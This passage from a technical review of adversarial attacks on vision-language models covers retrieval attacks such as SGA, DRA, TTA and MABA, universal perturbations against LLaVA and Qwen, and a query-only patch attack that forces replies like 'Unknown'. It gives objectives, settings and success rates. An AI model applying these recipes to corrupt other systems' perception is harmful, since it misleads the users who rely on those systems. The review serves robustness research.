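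On Flickr30k, with a budget of 2/255, Co-Attack had a success rate of 73.8% against CLIP's vision transformer, where success means removing the correct captions from first place. The rate was 64.0% for independent changes to the image and text, 56.2% for the image change alone and 19.6% for the word change alone. Co-Attack's advantage over an image-only attack was smaller on ALBEF, at 70.6% compared with 66.1%. On COCO, Co-Attack did slightly worse against ALBEF than independent changes, at 58.8% compared with 60.5%.

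Later papers give much higher figures for the same attack. Lu, Wang and colleagues reran it for *Set-level Guidance Attack* and report 93.3% against CLIP, up from the original 73.8%. Zhang, Yi and Sang may have reported the drop in retrieval accuracy in percentage points, whereas later researchers seem to count only the images that the model matched correctly before the attack. The original figures for finding an image from its caption fit this explanation, because they are higher for the top ten results (77.4%) than for first place (58.1%). That would be odd if they were shares of originally correct matches, but a drop in percentage points can be larger for the top ten because accuracy starts higher there.

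Other attacks also coordinate changes to the image and the text. *VLATTACK* perturbs each input separately and then searches for a combination that works. *CoGA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only the victim model's encoders and lets each input guide the changes to the other. In the paper's example, a model still counted two giraffes after changes to the image alone, to the question alone, and to both without coordination. It answered "one" only after the coordinated attack.

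### Set-level Guidance Attack: more than one correct caption

Co-Attack transfers poorly between models. When Lu and colleagues computed it on ALBEF, it succeeded on 77.2% of images against ALBEF but only 15.2% against TCL, which has the same architecture but different training. They attribute much of this drop to Co-Attack using a single caption. A picture of a dog in a garden can also match captions about a running animal or a white fence, so an image pushed away from one caption may stay close to another. Of the images on which Co-Attack succeeded against ALBEF, 50.5% failed against TCL because they still matched another correct caption.

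Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses about five captions per image and resizes the image to five scales, from half to one and a half times its original size. It has three steps. The attacker first changes a word in each caption to make it less similar to the clean image. Then, with $r_s(x')$ as the attacked image at scale $s$, the attacker looks for the image that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_s \cos\big(f(r_s(x')),\, g(y'_i)\big).$$

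Finally, the attacker chooses the altered caption again, this time to be as dissimilar as possible to the attacked image.

Because all the vectors have length 1, the double sum is proportional to the dot product of two averages, one over the captions and one over the scaled images. SGA thus moves the image away from the average of the caption vectors. A detail mentioned in only one of the five captions has a fifth of the weight of content mentioned in all of them.

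SGA raised the success rate against TCL from 15.2% to 45.4%, and the share of failures due to other captions fell to 28.9%. Against CLIP's vision transformer, the success rate rose less, from 23.6% to 33.4%.

### How much the changed words contribute

Most of SGA's apparent transfer from ALBEF to CLIP probably comes from changing the text. With ALBEF as the surrogate, changing one word per caption and leaving the image alone succeeded against CLIP 29.3% of the time, and the full SGA attack added only four percentage points. Changing only the image with PGD succeeded 9.0% of the time.

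Some of the changed captions are also no longer true. The supplement to *Transform to Transfer* (2026) gives several examples from a later attack that also changes one word. A woman's pink dress becomes turquoise, a baseball catcher becomes a pitcher, and snowmobile riders become bike riders. A model that stops matching the picture of the pink dress with the turquoise caption is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack.

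Captioning is a cleaner test of the image perturbation, because the victim model receives no caption. Lu and colleagues computed attacked images on ALBEF and gave them to BLIP, which can write captions. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 on clean images to 125.5 with Co-Attack and 116.0 with SGA. SGA lowered the score by more than twice as much as Co-Attack, but BLIP still kept 87% of its clean score under SGA.

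### DRA and TMM: relying less on the surrogate

Gao, Jia and colleagues, in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024), argue that SGA still fits its surrogate too closely. Its scaled copies all come from the current attacked image, which is itself a product of the surrogate's gradients. The clean image doesn't depend on the surrogate at all. Their attack, DRA, therefore takes five samples at each step from the triangle between the clean image $x$, the previous attacked image and the current one:

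$$e = a\,x + b\,x'_{t-1} + c\,x'_t, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

It computes a step from each sample, keeps the sample whose step moves the current image furthest from the caption, and applies SGA's scaling to that sample. The altered caption must also move away from all three corners, with the clean image given a weight of 0.6.

With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, DRA raised the success rate from 87.9% to 91.6% against TCL and from 36.7% to 46.3% against CLIP's vision transformer. When Gao and colleagues removed each part in turn, the new text step mattered more against CLIP and the new image sampling more against TCL. The gain from the image perturbation was again smaller in captioning, where BLIP's CIDEr score was 91.4 after SGA and 88.3 after DRA.

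The first part of TMM, from *Transferable Multimodal Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024), attacks features that the image and text share. It uses the attention between the two inputs to find the words and image regions the model relies on for its decision, then replaces those words and gives those regions more of the perturbation budget. Different models should rely on many of the same shared features, which would help the attack transfer.

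The second part adds features on which the two inputs differ by making the fused representations orthogonal. This goes further than lowering one similarity score, after which a model may still recover the match from other features that the image and text share. But the attack needs a surrogate model with attention between image and text, which ALBEF has and CLIP doesn't.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

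Most recent attacks still aim to break the match between image and text, but they search for the perturbation differently. *GLEAM* (Liu, Ouyang and Cui, 2025) combines global and local transformations of the image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for an attack's heavy reliance on its surrogate. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024), from the group that developed DRA, questions the objective and criticises earlier attacks for concentrating on a contrastive loss in the image-text feature space.

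The largest reported gain is from *Transform to Transfer*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its attack, TTA, differs from SGA in two main ways. It learns which combinations of transformations to use, whereas SGA applies the same scaling to every picture. It also uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path of images instead of taking it at a single point, so that the perturbation depends less on local quirks of the surrogate.

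The table gives success rates on Flickr30k for attacks computed on ALBEF with a budget of 8/255. LSSA is another transfer attack, which also shuffles parts of the image. In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the correct captions drop out of the top ten.

| Attack | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP, ResNet | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, transformer: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 93.7% | 24.3% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
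| Co-Attack | 97.1% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 29.8% | 6.6% |
| SGA | 99.9% | 87.9% | 39.6% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| DRA | 99.9% | 91.6% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 17.2% |
| LSSA | 99.9% | 96.2% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 25.8% |
| TTA | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 78.7% |

The attacks differ most clearly in their top-ten results. DRA removed the correct captions from first place almost half the time against CLIP's transformer, but they usually stayed among the ten best matches. TTA usually removed them from the top ten as well, so the model was doing much more than confusing similar scenes. TTA was weaker in the opposite direction. When computed on CLIP's ResNet and used against ALBEF, it removed the correct captions from first place 55.2% of the time and from the top ten 26.7% of the time.

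TTA also changes one word per caption, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the image. The captioning results suggest that the image perturbation is strong too. According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, TTA lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 28.5, while LSSA lowered it to 63.4. Attacks therefore seem to have improved since SGA, but the models tested are much older and smaller than current vision-language models.

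### From matching to generated answers

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues applied the image-text objective to generative models in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, computing each attack with the model's vision encoder and a matching text encoder, but not its language model. For captioning, they averaged the vectors of five human captions, and for object recognition they used a label naming the main object.

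Their main attack used PGD to maximise the cross-entropy loss. With $s_y$ as the image's similarity to the correct text and $s_j$ as its similarity to each candidate text, the loss is

$$-s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

If every similarity falls by the same amount, the changes in the two terms cancel and the loss stays the same. The attacker therefore has to reduce the correct text's similarity to the image relative to that of the other texts, so this loss avoids the weakness of the basic objective.

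Cui and colleagues measured how often each model's caption was still closest to one of the human captions for its image after an attack. With 20 steps at 8/255, the rate fell from 36.6% to 13.1% for LLaVA, from 32.3% to 1.4% for BLIP-2 and from 37.8% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP. The attack was much weaker on LLaVA when it used another model's encoder. LLaVA's accuracy at naming the main object fell from 87.5% to 48.3% when the attack used its own encoder, but only to 82.8% when it used BLIP-2's.

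Under attack, the models answered questions much better than they captioned images. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.4% to 64.4%. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it fell only from 71.6% to 68.8%, probably because the question's text is often enough to answer it.

Extra context in the prompt also helped. Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA for a one-sentence description of each type of object, then added the correct object's description to the question "What is the main object in this image?". The next table gives the accuracy of the answers.

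| Model | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with description | Attacked, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 48.3% | 93.7% | 73.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.5% | 28.6% | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.9% | 21.1% | 88.9% | 66.9% |

Cui and colleagues suggest that the description helps the model recover the object's attributes from the damaged image. But the description also reveals the answer. With a perturbation large enough for a person to see, BLIP-2's accuracy with the description rose to 98.4%, higher than on clean images. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the model was probably repeating the object from the prompt without using the image. A user who needs to ask what is in an image couldn't supply such a description.

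They therefore tried a version that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. For each of 20 possible objects, they gave LLaVA a description and asked whether the object was present, then chose the object with the most confident answer. Accuracy on COCO fell from 98.4% to 65.3% under attack, a relative loss of 34%, compared with 45% for the plain question. Part of this improvement may come from the easier format, since the same change raised accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 28.1% to 90.6%.

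### Why detailed answers can survive

Like the end-to-end loss, the image-text objective doesn't reward damage to details that the caption leaves out. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, LLaVA still answered correctly when asked whether an attacked photograph of a plane was taken at sunset, but got the plane's colour wrong. On VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what", which often concern the main object, and much less on questions beginning with words such as "is" or "has". Correct guesses on yes/no questions may explain part of that difference.

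An attack can greatly lower an image's overall similarity to its caption while leaving most of the image intact, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose this similarity were the average score of 256 patches, where the 64 patches that show a horse score 0.9 each and the 192 background patches score 0.1 each. The average is 0.30. If the attack lowers only the horse patches to 0.1, the average falls to 0.10, as in the retrieval example. In a real encoder, some of the damage would spread to other patches.

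Most of these attacks also measure the match with a summary vector, while LLaVA's language model takes the patch tokens as input. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of targeted attacks, because global features omit much of the local information in patch tokens. Zhang, Yi and Sang had earlier compared the two approaches on ALBEF, changing only the image. Their success rate on Flickr30k was 20.5% when they attacked the summary vector of the fused representation and 60.0% when they attacked the whole fused representation.

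The results for generative models are similar. On general questions, VT-Attack's semantics loss spoiled less than half as many of Otter's answers as its feature loss on the patch tokens. VEAttack, which also attacks the patch tokens, removed 48% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255, while Cui and colleagues removed 18% of the 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy at 8/255. VEAttack ran for five times as many steps, so the difference may not be due entirely to the objective.

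## Attacks on the connector between vision and language

An attacker who targets the match between image and text measures the damage in CLIP's shared embedding space, but LLaVA's language model receives the connector's output instead. An attacker who ignores the connector therefore can't be sure that the damage will carry over to that output.

### How a connector can fail on its own

In most designs, the image reaches the language model only through the connector. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which training changes only a small network between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen, text-only language model.

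Connectors also change which images have similar embeddings. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours, among thousands of others, in the encoder's output and in the connector's. About half of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. For finding photographs of the same bird species, the connector's output was better than the encoder's in Qwen2.5-VL but worse in LLaVA. These images were all unaltered, but if connectors change the neighbours of ordinary images this much, how far an attack moves an image in the encoder's output is only a rough guide to how far it moves in the connector's.

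The effect of an attack also depends on the direction in which it shifts the connector's output. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compares how much a connector's output and text embeddings vary along each direction. In a model built on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, 71% of the output's variance lay along directions where text varies less than half as much. The language model was trained on little variation of this kind and can't make good use of it. Mei and colleagues' bound limits the size of the change that a linear connector passes on, but doesn't account for whether the language model responds to changes in that direction.

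### Building a stand-in

An attacker without access to the victim model's internals can download a public CLIP encoder that resembles the victim's. A substitute for the connector is harder to find, because developers train each connector to link a particular encoder and language model. The connector may be a small network that converts each token separately. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) describes the other main family as modules with learned queries that gather information from the whole image.

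*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a real connector, BLIP-2's Q-Former, as the stand-in. The Q-Former is a query-based module that condenses an image into 32 vectors. Its training has two stages, and the paper used the version from the end of the first, which had learned from image-text pairs but had not yet been fitted to a language model. The paper's targeted attack, IPGA, pulls the module's outputs towards a chosen caption and away from the correct one. The table compares its success rate with that of the best attack that used only encoders.

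| Victim | Connector | Best encoder-only attack | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former and linear layer | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | Linear layer | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear layer | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The gain was largest on two of the three models with a Q-Former, as one would expect if the attack works better when the stand-in resembles the victim. But the evidence is weak, because the gain on LLaVA-NeXT was 18% relative to its lower starting point, the same as on BLIP-2, and the two groups of victims also differ in their encoders. Cao and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it is closer to gray-box because they gave the surrogate each victim's own vision encoder.

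Li, Yang and colleagues presented MABA at USENIX Security 2026 as the first method for building a general stand-in connector under black-box conditions. IPGA came earlier, so MABA is new mainly because it learns its stand-in from CLIP's vectors alone and because none of its main victim models has the same vision encoder as the surrogate. MABA combines the stand-in with a separate attack on the encoder's intermediate layers.

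### First step: making the tokens alike

Take the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ at some layer of the surrogate encoder. MABA splits each one into the mean of all the tokens and a remainder:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i, \qquad r_i = z_i - \bar z.$$

Subtracting the mean, which holds what all patches have in common, leaves the remainders that distinguish them. Li, Yang and colleagues call these remainders the high-frequency component. They start from an earlier finding that attention in vision transformers acts as a smoothing filter, making tokens more alike from layer to layer. Their attack greatly strengthens this smoothing.

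The singular values of the matrix whose rows are the remainders measure how strongly the remainders vary. The square of the largest, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest total squared displacement of the tokens along any single direction. The square of the second, $\sigma_2^2$, is the largest along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. A few large singular values mean that a few directions account for most of the differences between patches.

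In an invented example with two tokens, the patch showing a horse is $(3, 1)$ and the patch showing grass is $(1, 3)$. Their mean is $(2, 2)$, and subtracting it leaves remainders of $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The remainders lie on one line and each has length $\sqrt 2$, so $\sigma_1^2 = 2 + 2 = 4$, $\sigma_1 = 2$, and the second singular value is zero. If the attack changes the tokens to $(2.1, 1.9)$ and $(1.9, 2.1)$, the mean is still $(2, 2)$, but $\sigma_1$ falls to 0.2 and a later layer can hardly distinguish the horse from the grass.

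MABA adds up the $k$ largest singular values, each raised to a power $\beta$, and averages the sum over a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\sigma_i^{(l)}\big)^{\beta}.$$

Li, Yang and colleagues used layers 12 to 17 of CLIP ViT-L/14, with $k = 10$ and $\beta = 2.5$. The power $\beta$ concentrates the attack on the largest values. In the example, the single term falls from 5.66 to 0.02.

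Dispersion Reduction, an attack from 2020, already minimises the variance of intermediate features, as Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) note in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*. $L_{\text{spec}}$ is closely related to this variance. If $\beta$ were 2 and the sum included every singular value, it would be the total squared distance of the tokens from their mean, averaged over the layers. MABA refines the earlier attack by concentrating on the few directions in which the tokens differ most.

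Unlike the feature loss in VT-Attack, this loss does not compare the attacked tokens with the clean ones. Adding $(5, 5)$ to both tokens in the example would move them far without changing any singular value. MABA therefore relies on its second step to move away from the image's original meaning.

### Second step: a learned projection

The second step relies on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a picture shows one of four equally likely scenes, two indoors and two outdoors. A caption that names the scene carries two bits of information about the picture. A caption that specifies only whether the scene is indoors or outdoors carries one bit, and a caption chosen at random carries none.

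MABA looks for the part of CLIP's shared space in which images and captions reveal the most about each other. It uses a matrix $A$ whose columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and replaces the image vector $f(x)$ and the caption vector $g(y)$ with the shorter vectors $A^\top f(x)$ and $A^\top g(y)$. For CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduces 768 dimensions to 676. Computing mutual information directly is impractical for such long vectors, so training maximises a lower bound:

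$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[m\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{m}\big],$$

where $m$ is a score for an image-caption pair, here based on cosine similarity. The bound rises when true pairs score high and shuffled pairs score low, much as in CLIP's own training.

The attacker then holds $A$ fixed and lowers the similarity between the projected image and its projected caption. The two steps together give

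$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \cos\big(A^\top f(x+\delta),\, A^\top g(y)\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{spec}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.36$. The published equations have a sign error. They maximise the negative similarity and then add $L_{\text{spec}}$, which would enlarge the singular values instead of suppressing them. The version above follows the description of the method. Li, Yang and colleagues ran it for 30 steps with a budget of 16/255. They also borrowed DRA's way of sampling images between the clean picture and its attacked versions.

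### What the singular values show

Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether other attacks also suppress these directions by measuring the singular values of attacked images in the last block of four encoders: CLIP ViT-L/14, EVA-G, SigLIP-SO400M and InternViT-300M. All four attacks they tested (AttackVLM, AnyAttack, FOA and MABA) shrank the ten largest normalised singular values and raised those ranked 11 to 50. Both effects were larger for stronger attacks.

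The shared effect of the first three attacks is informative because none of them has a term involving singular values. MABA's effect on three encoders it was not computed on is also notable. MABA's larger effect on its own surrogate is less surprising, since it optimises for something very similar there.

The rise in ranks 11 to 50 may be partly a product of the normalisation, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose there are only two singular values, 3 and 1, which make up 75% and 25% of their sum. If an attack halves the first and leaves the second alone, the shares become 60% and 40%, so the second appears to rise although it hasn't changed. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that features added by the attack take over the representation, but a fall in the old features would produce the same chart. Unnormalised values would show which explanation is right, and images with random noise would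 show how much of the fall is specific to attacks.

### The ablations

Li, Yang and colleagues don't report removing MABA's components one at a time. The closest they come is a sensitivity test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which they varied the share of singular values suppressed from 0%, which switches off the first step, to 25%. The attack worked best at 5%, their default, so the first step seems to contribute. When they varied $\beta$ between 1.5 and 3.5, the attack worked best at 2.5. They suggest that a larger value makes the attack concentrate on flattening the tokens at the expense of changing the meaning. Since Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also one of the models attacked in the main comparison, the default settings may suit it particularly well.

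The paper's appendix compares MABA with other untargeted attacks on image-text retrieval. The table gives success rates on Flickr30k, averaged over image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, for attacks computed on CLIP ViT-B/16. SA-AET is a later attack from the group that developed DRA.

| Attack | CLIP, ResNet | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 58.0% | 31.6% | 31.9% |
| DRA | 76.7% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
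| SA-AET | 80.4% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| MABA | 84.0% | 68.0% | 67.9% |

MABA led SA-AET by 4 to 8 points here and by 6 to 8 points on COCO. MABA uses DRA's sampling, so the sampling alone can't explain its lead of 7 to 16 points over DRA. But the two attacks differ in other ways, and the test doesn't separate the contribution of the singular values from that of the projection.

None of the models in this table has a connector to a language model, so MABA's advantage on them must come from something other than imitating a connector.

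The appendix also reports that MABA lowers the estimated mutual information between images and captions more than the three targeted attacks do, in CLIP, EVA-G and SigLIP. The estimate uses cosine similarity as the score $m$. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the estimate can't exceed 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, which is too little to identify one of eight equally likely captions. When the cosines vary little, the estimate is close to the average similarity of true pairs minus that of shuffled pairs. A lower estimate therefore means roughly that images are no longer as much closer to their correct captions than to other captions. This result is good evidence that the mismatch carries over to other CLIP-type models, but it adds little to a direct measurement of similarity and involves no connector.

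### Does the projection imitate a connector?

MABA's projection differs from a real connector in almost every respect. According to *Lost in Embeddings*, LLaVA's connector uses a network with 21 million parameters to convert 576 patch tokens of length 1,024 into 576 vectors of length 4,096. MABA's projection shortens a single vector that summarizes the whole image.

The projection can't reshape the space much either. If $A$ kept all 768 dimensions, it would only rotate or reflect vectors, leaving every cosine unchanged. Rotating the 676 remaining dimensions also has no effect on the cosines, so training can change them only through the choice of which 92 dimensions to discard. Real connectors distort the space far more. Li, Tang and colleagues averaged each image's tokens, equalised the dimensions, and then tried to match connector outputs to encoder outputs by a rotation. The fit was poor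 for all three of their models.

The projection might help for a simpler reason. As with the basic image-text objective, an attack can waste effort on the component that all caption vectors share. This component doesn't help distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, so training may discard it. The attack would then have to target the parts that differ between captions. This would improve the image-text objective and explain the gains in retrieval, but it would not make $A$ a model of the connector. Li, Yang and colleagues don't report which dimensions training removed, so this explanation is also untested.

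Two experiments that would take little compute could help clarify the role of $A$. One would remove the projection, and the other would discard 92 dimensions at random. If discarding dimensions at random worked as well as $A$, the training on mutual information would be unnecessary.

### Training on the test images

Li, Yang and colleagues trained the projection on the standard COCO test split and drew the 1,000 images for their main experiments from the same split. In the retrieval experiments, the training pairs also came from the test data. The projection could therefore adapt to the images and captions it was later used to attack.

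This reveals nothing about the victim models. The attacker needs a correct caption for each image anyway, and could in principle retrain the projection for every new collection of images. The choice of 92 dimensions is limited, so the advantage may be small. But the results don't show how well one trained projection works on new images, which matters to an attacker who reuses it. Training on COCO's much larger training split would have avoided this problem.

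### The choice of rivals

In the captioning tests, MABA did more damage than the three targeted attacks on all seven open models. Li, Yang and colleagues ran every iterative attack for 30 steps. Targeted attacks usually need more steps than untargeted ones, so the limit probably favoured MABA. On the other hand, AnyAttack and FOA each used three surrogate encoders, while MABA used only one.

The natural baselines for MABA were other untargeted attacks on vision-language models. VT-Attack (Wang et al., 2024) and VEAttack (Mei et al., 2025) had already been published, but the MABA paper tested neither. It included SGA, DRA and SA-AET in its retrieval experiments but didn't test their images on any generative model. MABA's large effect on generated captions is well supported, but its lead over other untargeted attacks has been shown only for retrieval.

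### How much of the weakness lies in the connector

Other recent work attributes most of the weakness to the vision encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan trained LLaVA's connector and language model on attacked images. This training made the model worse on both clean and attacked images when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder. When the encoder had already been hardened against attacks, the training raised caption scores under attack by 1.9 CIDEr points, compared with the 28 points gained by switching to such an encoder from earlier hardened ones. A connector apparently can't learn to repair tokens that the encoder has badly corrupted, though the experiment doesn't isolate the connector because the language model was trained along with it.

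A cleaner test would keep the encoder and the language model fixed, train different connectors between them, and give the resulting models the same attacked images. Any difference in the damage would then be due to the connector. The frozen set-up in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* would suit this test.

*Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why encoder attacks transfer poorly, neither of which involves the connector. First, different models attend to different regions of an image. Second, one object is spread over several overlapping tokens, so damaging some of them leaves others intact. MABA's first step may help with the second problem, because it acts on patterns across all tokens at once.

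Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues offer another account based on singular values, here those of the model's weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches some input directions and shrinks others almost to nothing. Their white-box attack, SSGRA, steers tokens into the directions that selected layers shrink, so that information is lost. They found evidence that ordinary attacks do this too. An attack that only lowered the similarity between clean and attacked tokens also moved the tokens towards these directions in some of the feed-forward layers they examined, but not in the attention layers.

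SSGRA, with budgets between about 0.5/255 and 1.3/255, changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions much more than six other attacks did, but its lead on Gemma 3 was at most about 3%. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers that strongly shrink some directions. Their counts only partly support this. Such layers make up 24.9% of those examined in Qwen2.5-VL and 12.2% in Gemma 3, but LLaVA-1.5 has the highest share, 27.7%, and SSGRA's lead was much smaller there than on Qwen2.5-VL. The counts combine layers from the encoder, the connector and the language model. Mei and colleagues' measurement suggests that LLaVA-1.5's connector doesn't strongly shrink any direction, so information lost in this way is probably lost in other layers.

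## Perturbations that carry over to other images, prompts and models

Computing a new perturbation for every image on the victim's own encoder takes time and requires access to that encoder. A reusable perturbation saves the attacker both, but it has to keep working when the image, the user's question or the model changes. Each kind of reuse has to be tested separately, because a perturbation may spoil every answer LLaVA gives about one photograph and have no effect on a second photograph or on a model with a different encoder.

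Attacks on the vision encoder carry over to other prompts with almost no extra effort, because in most designs the encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the prompt. Making them carry over to other images and models takes more effort.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker can add to any picture. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024, since revised), Kim, Kim and colleagues computed one pattern for each vision encoder from 200,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255. They used no text or language model.

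They first looked for the part of the encoder where a perturbation does the most damage further on. In an attention layer, every patch vector produces a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of patch $i$ and the key of patch $j$ determines a weight $a_{ij}$, and the layer's output for patch $i$ is

$$\sum_j a_{ij} V_j.$$

Queries and keys thus determine which patches contribute their values $V_j$. Kim and colleagues computed separate universal perturbations against the queries, keys, values and attention weights in early, middle and late layers. They measured how much each perturbation changed the language model's hidden state just before it began its reply.

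On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the values in the middle layers worked best, lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked hidden states to 0.41. The next best target, the attention weights in the same layers, lowered it only to 0.76. The difference was much smaller on other models. Attacking the middle queries and values lowered the similarity to 0.730 and 0.733 respectively on InstructBLIP, and to 0.872 and 0.856 on Qwen2.5-VL. Values seem to be a useful target for other attacks too. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them in *V-Attack* for targeted attacks on models including GPT-4o, and report an average improvement of 36% over earlier methods.

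The final attack, VEV-UAP, maximises the average change in the values over the training pictures $X$ and a set of middle layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{|X||\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \Big[1 - \cos\big(V^{(l)}(x+\delta),\, V^{(l)}(x)\big)\Big].$$

For LLaVA-1.5 this took 3.2 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for universal attacks that run through the whole model. After the attack, the values in some layers showed nearly the same pattern for every image. This suggests that one perturbation can work on so many images because it largely replaces their content.

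In the table, a caption counts as changed if its similarity to the model's earlier caption, measured with a CLIP text encoder, is below 0.7. The clean column compares two captions the model wrote for the same unaltered picture.

| Victim | Captions changed, clean | Captions changed, attacked | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.2% | 95.3% | 80.0% | 0.3% |
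| LLaVA, with LLaVA-1.5's perturbation | – | – | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 6.9% | 99.1% | 75.6% | 46.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, with InstructBLIP's perturbation | 35.0% | 97.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.8% | 98.7% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

A model that merely couldn't see the picture would score higher than 0.3%, because it would still guess many yes/no questions correctly. Kim and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases under attack, so a user would notice the failure at once. InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL kept more than half of their accuracy on VQAv2. On ScienceQA, where the question's text often reveals the answer, Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 76.0% to 66.3%.

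Choosing middle-layer values mattered far more on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL. A universal perturbation that attacked the encoder's final output left LLaVA-1.5 with 72.1% accuracy on VQAv2, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL to 45.7%, only three points above its accuracy under VEV-UAP.

Saving the attacked pictures as high-quality JPEG files cut the share of changed captions to 49.1% on LLaVA-1.5, but only to 94.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Attacked pictures posted on a website that recompresses them would therefore lose much of their effect on LLaVA-1.5 but little on Qwen2.5-VL.

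MiniGPT-4's result shows that one pattern can affect models built on different language models, since MiniGPT-4 uses LLaMA2-7B and InstructBLIP uses Vicuna-13B. The two LLaVA models in the VQAv2 test both use Vicuna-13B. The models in each pair share a vision encoder, so neither result is evidence about reuse across encoders.

### A patch tuned from replies alone

The attack in *Pandora's Box* uses only the model's replies to tune a visible patch, a small square that replaces part of the picture, whereas Kim and colleagues needed the encoder's weights. The attack is formally targeted, usually at the reply "Unknown".

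Liu, Yang and colleagues first try random patterns at random positions for a square 64 pixels wide, and keep the combination whose replies are closest to the target text. They then improve the pattern by trial and error. At each step they add several faint noise patterns $\delta_k$ to the patch, paste the results onto pictures and ask questions from three tasks: classification, captioning and visual question answering. They record $\sigma_k = 1$ if the average similarity between the replies and the target exceeds 0.55, and $\sigma_k = -1$ if it doesn't. When the results are mixed, the direction of the update is the average of

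$$(\sigma_k - \bar\sigma)\,\delta_k,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the $\sigma_k$. This moves the patch towards noise patterns that helped and away from those that didn't. A further weight makes the step longer after an improvement. On LLaVA with pictures from DALL-E 3, this weight raised the final similarity to "Unknown" from 0.696 to 0.837.

An attacker who learns from a model's replies has to make an effort to find a perturbation that works across prompts, because the replies depend on the questions. When Liu, Yang and colleagues tuned the patch on one task instead of three, its average similarity over all tasks fell from 0.837 to 0.733. Tuning it on 100 pictures instead of 500 lowered the similarity to 0.756.

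They also tested finished patches on other datasets and models. On VQAv2 pictures, the similarity between LLaVA's replies and "Unknown" was 0.462 with no patch, 0.829 with a patch tuned on VQAv2 and 0.587 with a patch tuned on COCO. The COCO patch therefore achieved only about a third of the VQAv2 patch's gain. Patches moved from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4, Flamingo or BLIP-2 kept more of their effect, achieving between 60% and 73% of the gain from a patch made for that model.

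Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the drop between datasets to differences in their images. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because VQAv2's images come from COCO. Overfitting to the 500 tuning images could produce the same pattern, especially if some of those images were also used in the test.

### A printed patch

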